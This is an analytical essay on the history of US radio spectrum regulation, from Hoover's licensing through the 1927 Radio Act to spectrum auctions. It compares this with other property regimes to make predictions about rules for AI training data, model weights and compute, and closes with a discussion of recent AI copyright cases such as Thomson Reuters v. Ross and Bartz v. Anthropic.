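Hoover began to refuse new licences, but in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) an appeals court ruled that he had no power to do so, although he could choose a station's wavelength. He then opened about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA, the radio company at the centre of the patent pool, while educational and religious stations fared worse. When the new channels filled up, Hoover left existing stations where they were, made some of them share hours, and stopped processing applications despite the court's ruling. His inspectors enforced the assignments. Slides from a Hudson Institute (2015) event reproduce a telegram in which the evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson told Hoover to call off his "minions of Satan" and let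 her station reopen.

The department treated a licence as attached to the equipment, so whoever bought a station got its frequency too. In September 1926 AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million, $200,000 for the equipment and $800,000 for the frequency. The Chicago Federation of Labor, which applied for a free licence, learned in January 1926 that no channels were left. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying a station would cost the federation $250,000.

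Established broadcasters liked this system but knew it had little legal basis. At a conference Hoover held in November 1925, they asked that there be no new licences, no further sharing of hours and no redistribution of frequencies. The conference also voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by about half. The new National Association of Broadcasters wanted Congress to base licensing on public "convenience and necessity", with due consideration for existing stations.

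### Seven months without rules

Zenith, a company with a station in Chicago, deliberately broadcast on a wavelength Hoover had not assigned to it, and the government prosecuted it. In April 1926 a federal district court ruled in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* that Hoover could not restrict a station's wavelength or hours. On 8 July the acting attorney general, William Donovan, agreed. Hoover now had to license every applicant, and each station could choose its own frequency, power and hours. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air and a similar number had changed wavelength, in a band with room for only 96 channels.

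Hoover did not appeal, although the *Intercity* ruling gave him some support, and he refused to organise a voluntary truce that nearly all broadcasters wanted. Hazlett thinks Hoover let the disorder spread to force Congress to act. In a later book, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Hazlett's Political Spectrum*, Hazlett writes that Hoover "created a problem in order to solve it". Officials in Hoover's department welcomed the Zenith ruling because they expected it to produce a new law. But Hoover had just received formal advice that he lacked the power to intervene, so his inaction alone doesn't prove he had a plan.

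Meanwhile, the courts had begun to make their own rule. The Chicago Tribune's station, WGN, had broadcast at 302.8 metres (about 990 kilohertz) since December 1925. Moultry, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, puts its audience at more than 500,000. In September 1926 a rival station moved to within 40 kilohertz of WGN's frequency, and the Tribune sued in an Illinois state court. The rival argued that 40 kilohertz was enough separation and blamed any remaining noise on listeners' cheap receivers.

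Judge Francis Wilson ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilohertz from WGN's frequency until a final hearing. He reasoned that the law protected a trade name once a business had made it known to customers, and that WGN had likewise spent time and money teaching listeners where to find it. He concluded that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". This is close to what Demsetz would predict, since custom and precedent produced a property right once crowding made one worthwhile. But the ruling was a temporary order from one trial court, and no higher court had endorsed it.

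### The Radio Act of 1927

Congress rejected the idea that first use could make a station the owner of its frequency. A joint resolution of December 1926, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, limited broadcasting licences to 90 days and required a written waiver of any claim to a wavelength. Congress's *United States Radio Act of 1927*, enacted on 23 February 1927, allowed private use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof". It required applicants to give up any claim based on previous use, the ground on which WGN had won. The waiver requirement is still in force as *47 USC 304*.

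The Act created a Federal Radio Commission of five members, one from each region of the country. The commission could grant licences for up to three years if doing so would serve "public interest, convenience, or necessity," a phrase the Act did not define.

Hazlett believes the *Oak Leaves* decision pushed Congress to act. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) cites Charlotte Twight's objection that Congress had started months earlier. The hearings support Twight on the origin of the idea, because Senator Robert Howell had proposed a similar waiver in January 1926, ten months before Judge Wilson's opinion. The decision may still have made the matter more urgent.

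### General Order 40

The commission first returned stations to the frequencies Hoover's department had given them, a form of grandfathering. It then refused to widen the broadcast band, arguing that needing new receivers for the extra channels would inconvenience listeners. Hazlett points out that old receivers would still have picked up the old channels, so their owners would have lost nothing. In July 1927 the commission declined to renew 83 licences.

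In 1928 Congress ordered the Federal Radio Commission to divide licences equally among the country's five radio regions, after complaints that the South had too few stations. The commission responded with General Order 40, which took effect that November. Of the 90 channels not reserved for Canada, the commission made 40 into clear channels, on which a single station could broadcast at night at high power and reach distant listeners. Some 600 other stations had to share the remaining 50, mostly at lower power and often with shared hours.

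Large commercial stations gained most. Of 24 clear-channel stations the commission created after the 1927 Act, 21 were network affiliates. Some large stations received permission to use 50,000 watts, ten times the previous maximum. The commission issued a rule limiting how much network programming clear-channel stations could duplicate, but postponed it before it took effect, according to the Department of Commerce's *Radio Service Bulletin*.

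Almost all the educational stations received only part-time hours. Their number fell from 98 in 1927, about 13 percent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, about 7 percent. These percentages imply that the number of other stations fell by only about an eighth. General Order 40 was only part of the cause. The decline had begun before the order, since as many as 151 colleges and universities had received licences by the end of 1924, and the new technical standards may have required equipment that colleges could not afford. But a college station with only a few hours at unpopular times had little chance of finding an audience.

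In 1929 the commission said that, between two stations with otherwise equal claims, it would favour the one with the longer record of continuous service. It denied that this gave stations a property right. In practice it had kept much of Judge Wilson's rule but could still make exceptions.

### Mistake, bargain or fear

For a long time, the usual explanation for radio regulation was that it was needed to prevent interference. Justice Felix Frankfurter took this view in 1943, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the government's rules for broadcasting networks, and he compared radio regulation to traffic control.

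Ronald Coase replied in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that almost everything people want is scarce. Nobody can grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, and the usual solution is to give someone an exclusive right that can be sold. Coase argued that the government could define rights to frequencies in the same way and auction them. He thought Congress had regulated by mistake, because it had "never seriously faced" the possibility of using prices.

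Hazlett's evidence suggests that lawmakers knew about private ownership of frequencies and rejected it. In early 1926 the Commerce Department's solicitor explained to senators how stations were already trading frequencies, and Senator James Couzens objected that anyone who bought the apparatus controlled the situation. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Radio Act, thought business would sort out the chaos and was more concerned about who would control radio later. Representative Wallace White, who had written the rival House bill, said some members had expected the courts to recognise a right by first use. Lawmakers were less likely to have known about auctions, since Coase traced the first printed proposal to a law student, Leo Herzel, in 1951.

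Hazlett argues that broadcasters and politicians shared the rents. Stations received valuable frequencies for free, and the commission kept out newcomers, who could have claimed the empty frequencies above the broadcast band under a rule of first use. Politicians gained influence over who could broadcast and, less openly, over what was said on air. Dill rejected a suggestion that members of Congress stop lobbying the commission over individual licences. One estimate is that by 1975 the annual rent on free television licences had reached about $858 million in 1985 dollars.

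The broadcasters did not get everything they wanted, however. They had supported White's bill, which left licensing with Hoover, but Dill's commission prevailed. Hoover recalled that many broadcasters had wanted permanent private ownership, which *Oak Leaves* seemed to offer. Hazlett argues that protection from new competitors was worth more to them than ownership. That is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many rivals would have opened on the unused frequencies.

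David Moss and Michael Fein think Hazlett dismissed the public reasons for the Act too quickly. They argue that legislators accepted that a market could prevent interference, but feared that it would put political speech under the control of a few companies. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson told the House that if a trust bought every newspaper, independent papers could still start up, but if it bought the limited number of radio stations, the public would be helpless. Moss and Fein compare frequencies with votes, which a market would move to the people who valued them most, though few would call the result democratic.

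Parts of the Act fit this account well. It prohibited unlawful monopoly in radio and barred foreigners from holding licences. The foreign ban left station owners with fewer possible buyers, which did not obviously help them, although it also kept out foreign competitors. In 1941 the commission's successor used the public-interest test to restrict network contracts, and NBC, which RCA owned, had to sell one of its two networks.

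Moss and Fein have much more trouble explaining the refusal to widen the band. If Congress feared that too few people would control radio, adding channels was the obvious remedy. Moss and Fein suggest that regulators may have considered bland commercial networks less dangerous than stations run for a cause. That could explain why regulators preferred a network to a political or religious group, but not why they left usable frequencies empty.

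### What the debates and the 1934 Act can settle

The debates in Congress are strong evidence against Coase's account of what legislators knew, but they reveal less about motives. A senator who wanted influence over broadcasters and a sincere one would both have had every reason to talk about monopoly and democracy, and both would have opposed private ownership of frequencies. Moss and Fein accept that the legislators' real motives may never be known.

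Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, a sequel to the 1990 article, looks for evidence in what Congress did next. In 1934, after watching the system operate for seven years, Congress replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and re-enacted the 1927 law in whole. Hazlett concludes that Congress must have wanted the results, which supports the rent-sharing theory and contradicts the other two.

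Re-enactment is good evidence that Congress found the outcome acceptable, but weaker evidence of what a different set of members had intended in 1927. Legislators often keep an imperfect law because replacing it would reopen old disputes, and someone worried about private power might prefer three regulated networks to private ownership of the spectrum. A Senate vote the same year is more revealing. An amendment to reserve a quarter of broadcasting facilities for non-profit stations gave senators a specific way to get more varied voices on the air, and they rejected it by 42 votes to 23.

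The evidence suggests that fear of private control helped shape the Act, but that established broadcasters benefited much more from how the commission applied it than from the law itself. The commission granted most of the requests they are on record as making in 1925. Those decisions come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in the text of the Act does.

### FM moves up the dial

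FM, which the engineer Edwin Armstrong developed in the 1930s, was the next technology to need frequencies. It varies a wave's frequency instead of its strength, which removes most static. In 1940 the FCC set aside a band for FM between 42 and 50 megahertz. NAEB (1940), an association of educational broadcasters, told its members that the FCC had also slightly moved the channels reserved for educational stations so that listeners could receive both services on the same set.

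In 1945 the FCC moved FM to a band starting at 88 megahertz. The FCC's engineers predicted that in years of high sunspot activity, signals in the old band would bounce off the upper atmosphere and interfere with distant stations, but Armstrong disputed this. The move made about 400,000 receivers useless for the new service and forced some 50 stations to replace their transmitters.

Part of FM's old band went to television, in which RCA had invested heavily, and owners of AM stations gained years of protection from a better-sounding rival. FM did not overtake AM in audience until the late 1970s. These gains don't prove that RCA or the networks caused the move, since the engineering concern was real. But in 1927 regulators had refused to add channels because listeners would need new sets, and this time they made existing sets obsolete, which hurt the listeners and stations that had adopted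 FM early.

### Why auctions took 67 years

An agency that gives away a scarce permit, whether for a frequency or a quota of AI chips, has to choose among applicants on some basis other than price. For most of the twentieth century the FCC used comparative hearings, in which rivals argued over who would best serve the public interest. The winner paid nothing for the licence and could later sell the station at a profit. One economist estimated that about 80 percent of the profits of stations on the main television band were rents from their licences.

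Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, explains why politicians preferred to give licences away. The First Amendment prevents the government from telling newspapers what to print, but in 1969 the Supreme Court allowed more control over broadcasters, partly because the government had given them a privilege that others were denied. In 1974 an appeals court made the connection explicit, noting that Congress had licensed stations free of charge "as distinct from putting the channels up for bids". If stations had bought their frequencies, they could have claimed freedom closer to a newspaper's.

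The FCC rarely took a licence away, but the threat still influenced broadcasters. In the 1970s its chairman privately pressed the networks to keep early-evening programmes suitable for families. A trial court found that this violated the First Amendment. An appeals court set the judgment aside, in part because the pressure had been so informal. Hazlett reads such episodes as what politicians got from the bargain.

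Proposals to charge for frequencies began in 1927. The House passed a bill for licence fees in 1932, and the FCC imposed fees on its own authority in the 1970s until the courts made it refund them. Congress changed the system in stages, starting with services other than broadcasting.

| Method | When the US used it | How a new applicant got a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 1912 to 1927 | By occupying a free channel or buying a station |
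| Comparative hearings | From 1927, and still for broadcasting in the mid-1990s | By persuading the commission |
| Lotteries | From 1984, mainly for mobile phones | By luck |
| Auctions | From 1994, excluding broadcasting at first | By paying the government |

The lotteries attracted nearly 400,000 applications for 1,408 mobile-phone licences, or about 280 for each. Specialist firms mass-produced the paperwork. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on applying. Congress had refused to allow auctions, and Hazlett suspects it feared that if phone companies had to pay for frequencies, voters might ask why television stations did not.

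By 1990 mobile-phone licences in cities were worth about $80 billion, compared with $11.5 billion for all of broadcasting. Congress also wanted to reduce the budget deficit, and in 1993 it authorised auctions. It exempted broadcasters and the renewal of existing licences, which removed most of the opposition. The first auction opened in July 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act, and sold ten national licences for $617 million. By April 1996 winning bids totalled more than $20 billion, although some bidders later went bankrupt.

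### A second channel for television stations

The success of the auctions made the broadcasters' exemption harder to defend. The FCC was planning to give each existing television station a second channel for digital broadcasts, and estimates of the channels' value ranged from $12.5 billion to $70 billion. Senator John McCain proposed auctioning the channels instead, but the Senate rejected his proposal by 64 votes to 25. The House rejected a similar bill by 408 to 16. The National Association of Broadcasters ran advertisements calling the idea a "TV tax".

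The Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave existing stations first claim to the new channels. Stations could broadcast on these channels for free and would owe a fee only if they used them for certain other services. Corbett (1996), in *The Rise of Private Property Rights in the Broadcast Spectrum*, observes that the Act treated broadcasters as holders of rights they could exchange with the government. In return, the stations had to meet new public obligations, including three hours a week of educational programmes for children.

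The second channel served a public purpose because stations had to broadcast in both formats while people replaced their televisions. They were supposed to return the old channel afterwards, and full-power stations did so in 2009. This purpose justified lending stations extra spectrum during the transition, but not letting them use the digital channel for free after it. The FCC could have charged rent from that point without cutting off any viewers.

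In 2017 the government needed some of those frequencies for mobile internet. It paid 175 television stations about $10 billion to give up their channels or move to less valuable ones, although every licence had required its holder to waive any claim based on previous use.

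## When established firms won, when they lost, and what that predicts for AI

American broadcasters got most of what they wanted from their first regulator, while American database publishers got nothing from Congress. The table compares these cases with seven others on the five questions that apply to any founding rule.

| Founding rule | What established firms asked for and got | First owner | What the right covers | Length | Main exceptions | Who runs it |
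|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of Anne, 1710 | Booksellers asked for a right without limit and got a temporary one | Authors and their buyers; existing owners of old books | Printing a book | 14 years, twice; 21 for old books | Foreign-language imports | Stationers' Company (register), courts |
| US patents, 1790 to 1836 | No organised request | Inventors | Making, using or selling an invention | 14 years | Most foreigners could not apply | Patent Office from 1836, courts |
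| Recorded music, US, 1909 | Publishers and Aeolian asked for full control and got two cents a copy | Composers and publishers | Rolls and records of a song | 28 years, renewable | Older songs, coin-operated machines | Congress (price), courts |
| Radio licences, US, 1927 | Large stations asked for protection from newcomers and mostly got it | Existing stations | Using a frequency | Up to 3 years, renewable | No ownership | Federal Radio Commission |
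| Plant patents, US, 1930 | Nurseries asked for patents and got them | Breeders | Reproducing a variety from cuttings | 17 years | Seeds, tubers | Patent Office |
| Cable television, US, 1976 | Broadcasters asked for a veto and got none | Programme owners | Retransmitting distant programmes | As long as the copyright | Local stations and network programmes | Copyright Royalty Tribunal |
| Chip layouts, US, 1984 | Chip makers asked for a ban on copying and got it | Layout owners | Copying a layout | 10 years | Studying a rival's chip | Copyright Office |
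| Databases, EU, 1996 | Officials led; owners got a broad right | Whoever invested | Taking a substantial part | 15 years, renewable | Small parts | Courts |
| Databases, US, 1996 to 2004 | Publishers asked for a broad right and got nothing | Nobody | Nothing | None | None | Nobody |

Established firms did best in radio, plants and chips, where no rich industry opposed them. They got a reduced version of what they wanted in 1710 and 1909, and lost over cable television and American databases.

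### What recurs

Existing holders usually keep what they have. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but fisheries provide a much larger sample. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, from UHERO, an economic research group at the University of Hawaii, covers the world's major schemes for dividing a permitted catch into private shares. Past catches determined at least part of the allocation in 91 percent of these fisheries, and all of it in 54 percent. Only 3 percent used auctions. Past catches also roughly indicate who has invested in boats, so using them to allocate shares does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

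Renewal can make a right last much longer than its stated term. American broadcasting licences originally lasted at most three years, but Corbett argues that the 1996 Act made them virtually permanent.

Creators tend to make the public case for a right that intermediaries end up holding. Defoe did this for the booksellers and Burbank for the nurseries. Wu (2004), in *Copyright's Communications Policy*, quotes Sousa's warning to Congress that talking machines would make people lose their vocal cords, as their ancestors had lost their tails. A model letter for composers to send accused the "phonograph trust" of stealing their work, although publishers owned many of the songs.

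It is less clear that whoever keeps the records goes on to administer the new right. The Stationers' Company did, but Congress created new bodies to license radio stations and to set cable fees.

Bargains often disadvantage later entrants who had no part in them. Wu describes how an established distributor can use the law against a more efficient rival, either by denying the rival the works it needs or by letting the rival grow and taking a share of the income. American broadcasters tried the first approach in the 1960s, when federal rules required cable operators to get local stations' consent before bringing distant signals into the 100 largest markets. The stations gave that consent only once between 1968 and 1972.

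Such bargains are also hard to reopen. One compromise in the 1976 Act concerned when authors could reclaim their rights. Tushnet reports that the parties to it insisted any change would mean starting the negotiations over, and Congress changed very little.

### What breaks the pattern

Money matters less in lobbying than one might expect. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for four years. According to Chicago Reference's *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues write in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* that resources mattered so little mainly because most issues had both rich and poor groups on each side.

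Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner's result with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied more than 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of leading interest groups and industries predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be right if industries usually beat an unorganised public but not each other. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues similarly conclude that businesses can get their way when nobody opposes them, or when their opponents lack the resources to contest every issue.

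The nine cases mostly fit this. Donaldson, the piano-roll makers and the banks that used financial data all had money and a reason to fight. The exception is 1710, when Parliament limited the booksellers' right although no rich rival had asked it to. Lawmakers with their own view of the public interest can sometimes limit established firms' rights without pressure from a rival trade.

Courts matter partly because they decide what happens if the legislature does nothing. Cable operators, for example, could wait once they had won in the Supreme Court. In Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, Baumgartner says of the wealthy, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." That is less true of a new asset, because they may have no earlier victory to defend.

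When two strong industries fight and neither can win outright, the usual result is a compulsory licence. Music on the radio is a good test of this because the courts sided with the copyright owners. ASCAP, a society of composers and publishers that collects fees for public performances, won an appeals court ruling against a Cincinnati station in 1925. The broadcasters then failed to get Congress to change the law. They persuaded ten states to pass laws against ASCAP, but the courts struck these down.

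In 1941 the stations boycotted ASCAP's songs and instead played old music and songs from a rival society they had set up. The Justice Department also sued ASCAP under the antitrust laws, and ASCAP settled. Although ASCAP had won the legal argument, a revised settlement in 1950 left it without the power to refuse a license. It had to license every station on equal terms, and a court would set the fee if the two sides could not agree.

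These fights took about two decades each. The 1909 Act came 21 years after the first piano-roll ruling in 1888, ASCAP's first settlement came 18 years after an early radio ruling in 1923, and the 1976 Act came a little under 20 years after the broadcasters' first suits against cable. Wu argues that such fights last this long because neither side will settle while it can still hope for complete victory.

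Agreeing on a statute may not end the dispute. In *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History*, Litman (1987) found that some groups accepted the same wording for the 1976 Copyright Act but disagreed about what it meant.

Victor, a legal scholar, finds that regulators often set compulsory-licence royalties for music below the market rate so that new technologies could grow. That reason is much weaker when the buyer is already one of the world's richest companies. Agreeing to pay a royalty also doesn't guarantee that a technology will succeed. In 1992 makers of digital audiotape recorders accepted a royalty on each machine they sold in the United States, but the format failed, and Picker writes in *Copyright and Innovation* that copyright may have been the cause.

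Some new uses of copyrighted work require no payment. *Copyright's Law of Dissemination* contrasts satellite radio, which pays record companies a government-set royalty, with Google Books, which pays nothing for making books searchable.

### Who will write the rules for AI

For training data, the established intermediaries are publishers, record companies and collecting societies (which license works for many owners and pass on the fees). They face frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Both sides can afford long lawsuits and good lobbyists, so training data is the asset most likely to follow the history of recorded music and cable.

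No older industry has a claim to model weights, so frontier developers will most likely write the first property rules for them. Their opponents would be companies that publish their weights for anyone to use and companies that use distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Cloud companies could take either side, because they host models from many developers and some train their own.

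Compute already has owners under ordinary property law, but it is still undecided who may buy the most advanced chips and who gets priority when they are scarce. Chip makers and cloud companies have the best information about supply, but governments can restrict exports and are also large customers. This resembles radio in the 1920s, when officials needed the industry's cooperation but had their own reasons for wanting control.

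### Six predictions

1. **Models already trained will stay in use.** Through 2031, no statute or final court judgment in the United States, Britain or the European Union will force a frontier developer to withdraw a model it is still selling because of what it was trained on. One such order would refute this.

2. **Intermediaries will get at least half the money for training data.** This covers settlements and licensing schemes that publish how they divide payments. It fails if individual creators receive more than half in most of them.

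3. **Congress will ratify a bargain between the two sides.** If it passes a general law on training data before 2036, the main associations of rightholders and developers will have endorsed it, and it will let developers train for a fee without each owner's consent. A law passed over either side's opposition would refute this, as would one that gave owners a veto or made all training free. If Congress passes nothing, the prediction remains untested.

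4. **Newcomers will get worse terms than frontier developers.** By the end of 2031, at least one major publisher or record company will have given a frontier developer exclusive training rights to some material, or a lower price than smaller developers can get. The prediction fails if court records or official inquiries show that the major rightholders offer everyone the same terms.

5. **Nobody will get a special property right in model weights.** Frontier developers can use secrecy, contracts and laws against computer intrusion, much as chip makers came to rely on other protection. A statute creating such a right in the United States, Britain or the European Union before 2032 would refute this.

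6. **Governments that ration compute will favour existing holders.** When a government caps the supply of advanced chips or computing time and divides it among private applicants, most of it will go out according to past purchases, existing data centres or existing contracts. The prediction fails if either of the first two such schemes allocates most of its quota by auction, by lottery or in equal shares.

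The prediction about rationed compute has the broadest support, because the fisheries data do not depend on a few famous cases. The prediction about Congress is the riskiest, because it depends on an unusually stable American habit of negotiating copyright law, and European or Asian legislatures may well act first and differently.

### How far the cases can be trusted

Choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and reached different conclusions each time. The table has a similar weakness, because eight of its nine rows describe rights that came into existence, and historians have written most about the ones that caused a fight. It leaves out industries that asked quietly for a right and got nothing,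 or never thought to ask.

Less famous cases might look different. Negotiators dropped the database right from the 1998 statute, which also created a right in original boat-hull designs (Manz 1999, *Federal Copyright Law*). That fits the idea that a small trade succeeds when nobody powerful objects, but a fair test would need many more cases of small trades seeking rights, including failures.

The nine cases are also less independent than they look. Congress borrowed the 14-year term from England, and the people negotiating over cable knew about the music licence of 1909. All but one of the rules are British or American. The pattern might differ in countries where ministries draft the laws or courts have less power to upset a bargain.

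Predictions about training data also benefit from hindsight, because lawsuits and licensing deals were well under way by 2026 and some of the outcomes are already known. A correct prediction there therefore counts for less than one about model weights or rationed compute, where fewer rules exist.

The biggest difference between AI and the earlier cases may be wealth. Most of the earlier newcomers were poorer than the firms they challenged, but frontier AI developers are often as rich as the publishers and record companies suing them, or richer. Cable shows how much wealth can matter. In 1992 Congress gave broadcasters the right to refuse retransmission, a form of the veto they had wanted in the 1960s. Wu observes that cable was by then the dominant medium, and most broadcasters consented in return for extra channels instead of cash.

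Aeolian, with its exclusive song contracts, is the closest precedent for a rich newcomer. A frontier developer with private licences would also stand to lose from a compulsory licence, which would give its poorer rivals the same access. If enough developers bought private licences, they and the copyright owners might never need to ask Congress to enact a deal.

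## AI training data in the American courts

American judges are deciding who controls training data under a copyright statute that Congress passed in 1976. Their rulings will shape any later deal between copyright owners and developers, because the side that wins in court can wait to negotiate, as the cable operators did.

Training a language model requires copying text, which happens at nearly every stage. A developer downloads books, articles and web pages, removes duplicates and stray code, and converts the text into numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The model predicts the next fragment, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The finished weights aren't a readable collection of the texts, although models can memorise passages, especially ones that appear many times in the data. Copyright owners control copying even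 if nobody reads the copy, so a developer needs either permission or an exception.

The exception that developers rely on is fair use. The defendant has to prove it, and the judge weighs four factors:

1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a factual report;
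3. how much of the work the defendant took;
4. the effect on the market for the work, including markets the owner might plausibly enter later.

In 2023 the Supreme Court made the first factor harder for some defendants to win. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph, and Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The photographer also licensed pictures to magazines. The Court held that the two uses had much the same purpose, so the first factor favoured the photographer despite Warhol's new style.

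### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the two big American legal databases. In the 1990s its predecessor Thomson asked Congress for a right over databases and didn't get one. Anyone may copy court opinions. But Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each headnote to the passage it summarises.

Ross Intelligence, founded by three University of Toronto computer science students, wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain English and get back relevant passages from judicial opinions. It had about ten million opinions but needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. Thomson Reuters refused to give Ross a licence, according to the argument summarised in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Ross then hired another firm,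 LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos.

Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the memo writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore learned from both the Westlaw editors' wording and their matching of points to passages. Copyright covers the wording much more clearly than the matching, but the matching is more useful to a search engine.

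Thomson Reuters sued its competitor Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its service the next year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). No court decided whether Ross had broken the law until years later.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the question of fair use to a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he decided it for Thomson Reuters without a trial. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared them one by one and found that 2,243 were undeniably copied. He found that the second and third fair use factors favoured Ross, and the first and fourth favoured Thomson Reuters. Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025) quotes his reason for ruling for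 Thomson Reuters despite the even split: "factor two matters less than the others, and factor four matters more."

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. It first considered whether anyone could own a headnote. Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions, which belong to everyone. The court held that editors had to choose which point to cover, which facts to include and how to phrase them, and that these choices met copyright's low standard of originality. It left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words would qualify.

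Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because protecting the expression would amount to protecting the idea. The objection has some force for a one-sentence summary of a rule of law, since editors have few ways to state the rule accurately and briefly. The more readily courts protect such summaries, the closer publishers come to the control over facts that the Supreme Court denied them in *Feist*, the telephone directory case.

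On the first factor, Ross said it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The court accepted that this "arguably" made a slight difference but looked at what the training was for. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court distinguished Ross's copying from the copying in two kinds of case that Ross cited. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could lead readers to buy the books. Some software companies had copied code because they had no other way to make programs work together. Ross, however, could have written its questions from the opinions it already had, and the court remarked that "ease is not a justification for copying."

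The second factor slightly favored Ross because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Bibas had found that the third factor also favored Ross, but the appeals court disagreed. Ross argued that it had used only roughly 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08 percent. The court answered that Ross had taken more than it needed and that each headnote was a complete work. The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, which its executives hoped to replace, and some law firms had switched.

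### What the Ross ruling covers

Bibas also counted harm to a second market, the potential market for "data to train legal AIs", which he considered obvious (Sookman 2025, *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*). In 2023 he had thought a jury should decide whether that market was real, since Ross argued that Thomson Reuters would never sell headnotes as training data. By 2025 he expected Ross to show that no such market could exist, and Ross hadn't produced enough evidence (JD Supra, *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*).

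Accounts of the appeal differ on whether the ruling depended on a market for licences. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. But Brinsa explains the court's analysis of the fourth factor through substitution alone. The opinion's opening summary gives Ross's similar purpose and its ambition to compete as the reasons, and does not mention licences. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute. The narrower reading, based on substitution, is much better supported. A court that finds a defendant set out to take the plaintiff's customers can find harm without a lost licence fee.

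The opinion also says that Ross's system "was not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new, and calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately.

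The reasoning could help some plaintiffs far more than others. If judges look past the training process to the finished product, a newspaper can argue that a chatbot answering questions about the news competes with it, but a novelist whose books helped to train a coding assistant can't easily make that argument. Developers of general models can also argue more convincingly than Ross could that copying was necessary, because they need huge amounts of varied prose and can't write it themselves. Copyright owners will reply that developers can buy licences.

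### Bartz and Kadrey

Two trial judges in San Francisco had already ruled on generative models in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over the use of pirated books to train its Llama models.

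| | *Ross* (appeal, 2026) | *Bartz* (trial court, 2025) | *Kadrey* (trial court, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the work | Slightly for | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | Against | For | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | For, on the evidence presented |
| Was the training fair use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Were there pirated copies? | No | Yes, and keeping them in a library was not fair use | Yes, but the judge treated the downloads as part of the training |

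In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. They argued instead that the training would produce a flood of competing works, and Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In his view, copyright protects authors from copying, not from competition. He also approved the scanning of purchased books, since Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not passed copies on.

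Alsup treated the pirated books separately. Anthropic had put them in a permanent library, including books it might never use for training, and he held that a later fair use could not excuse building that library from pirated copies. He ordered a trial on those copies.

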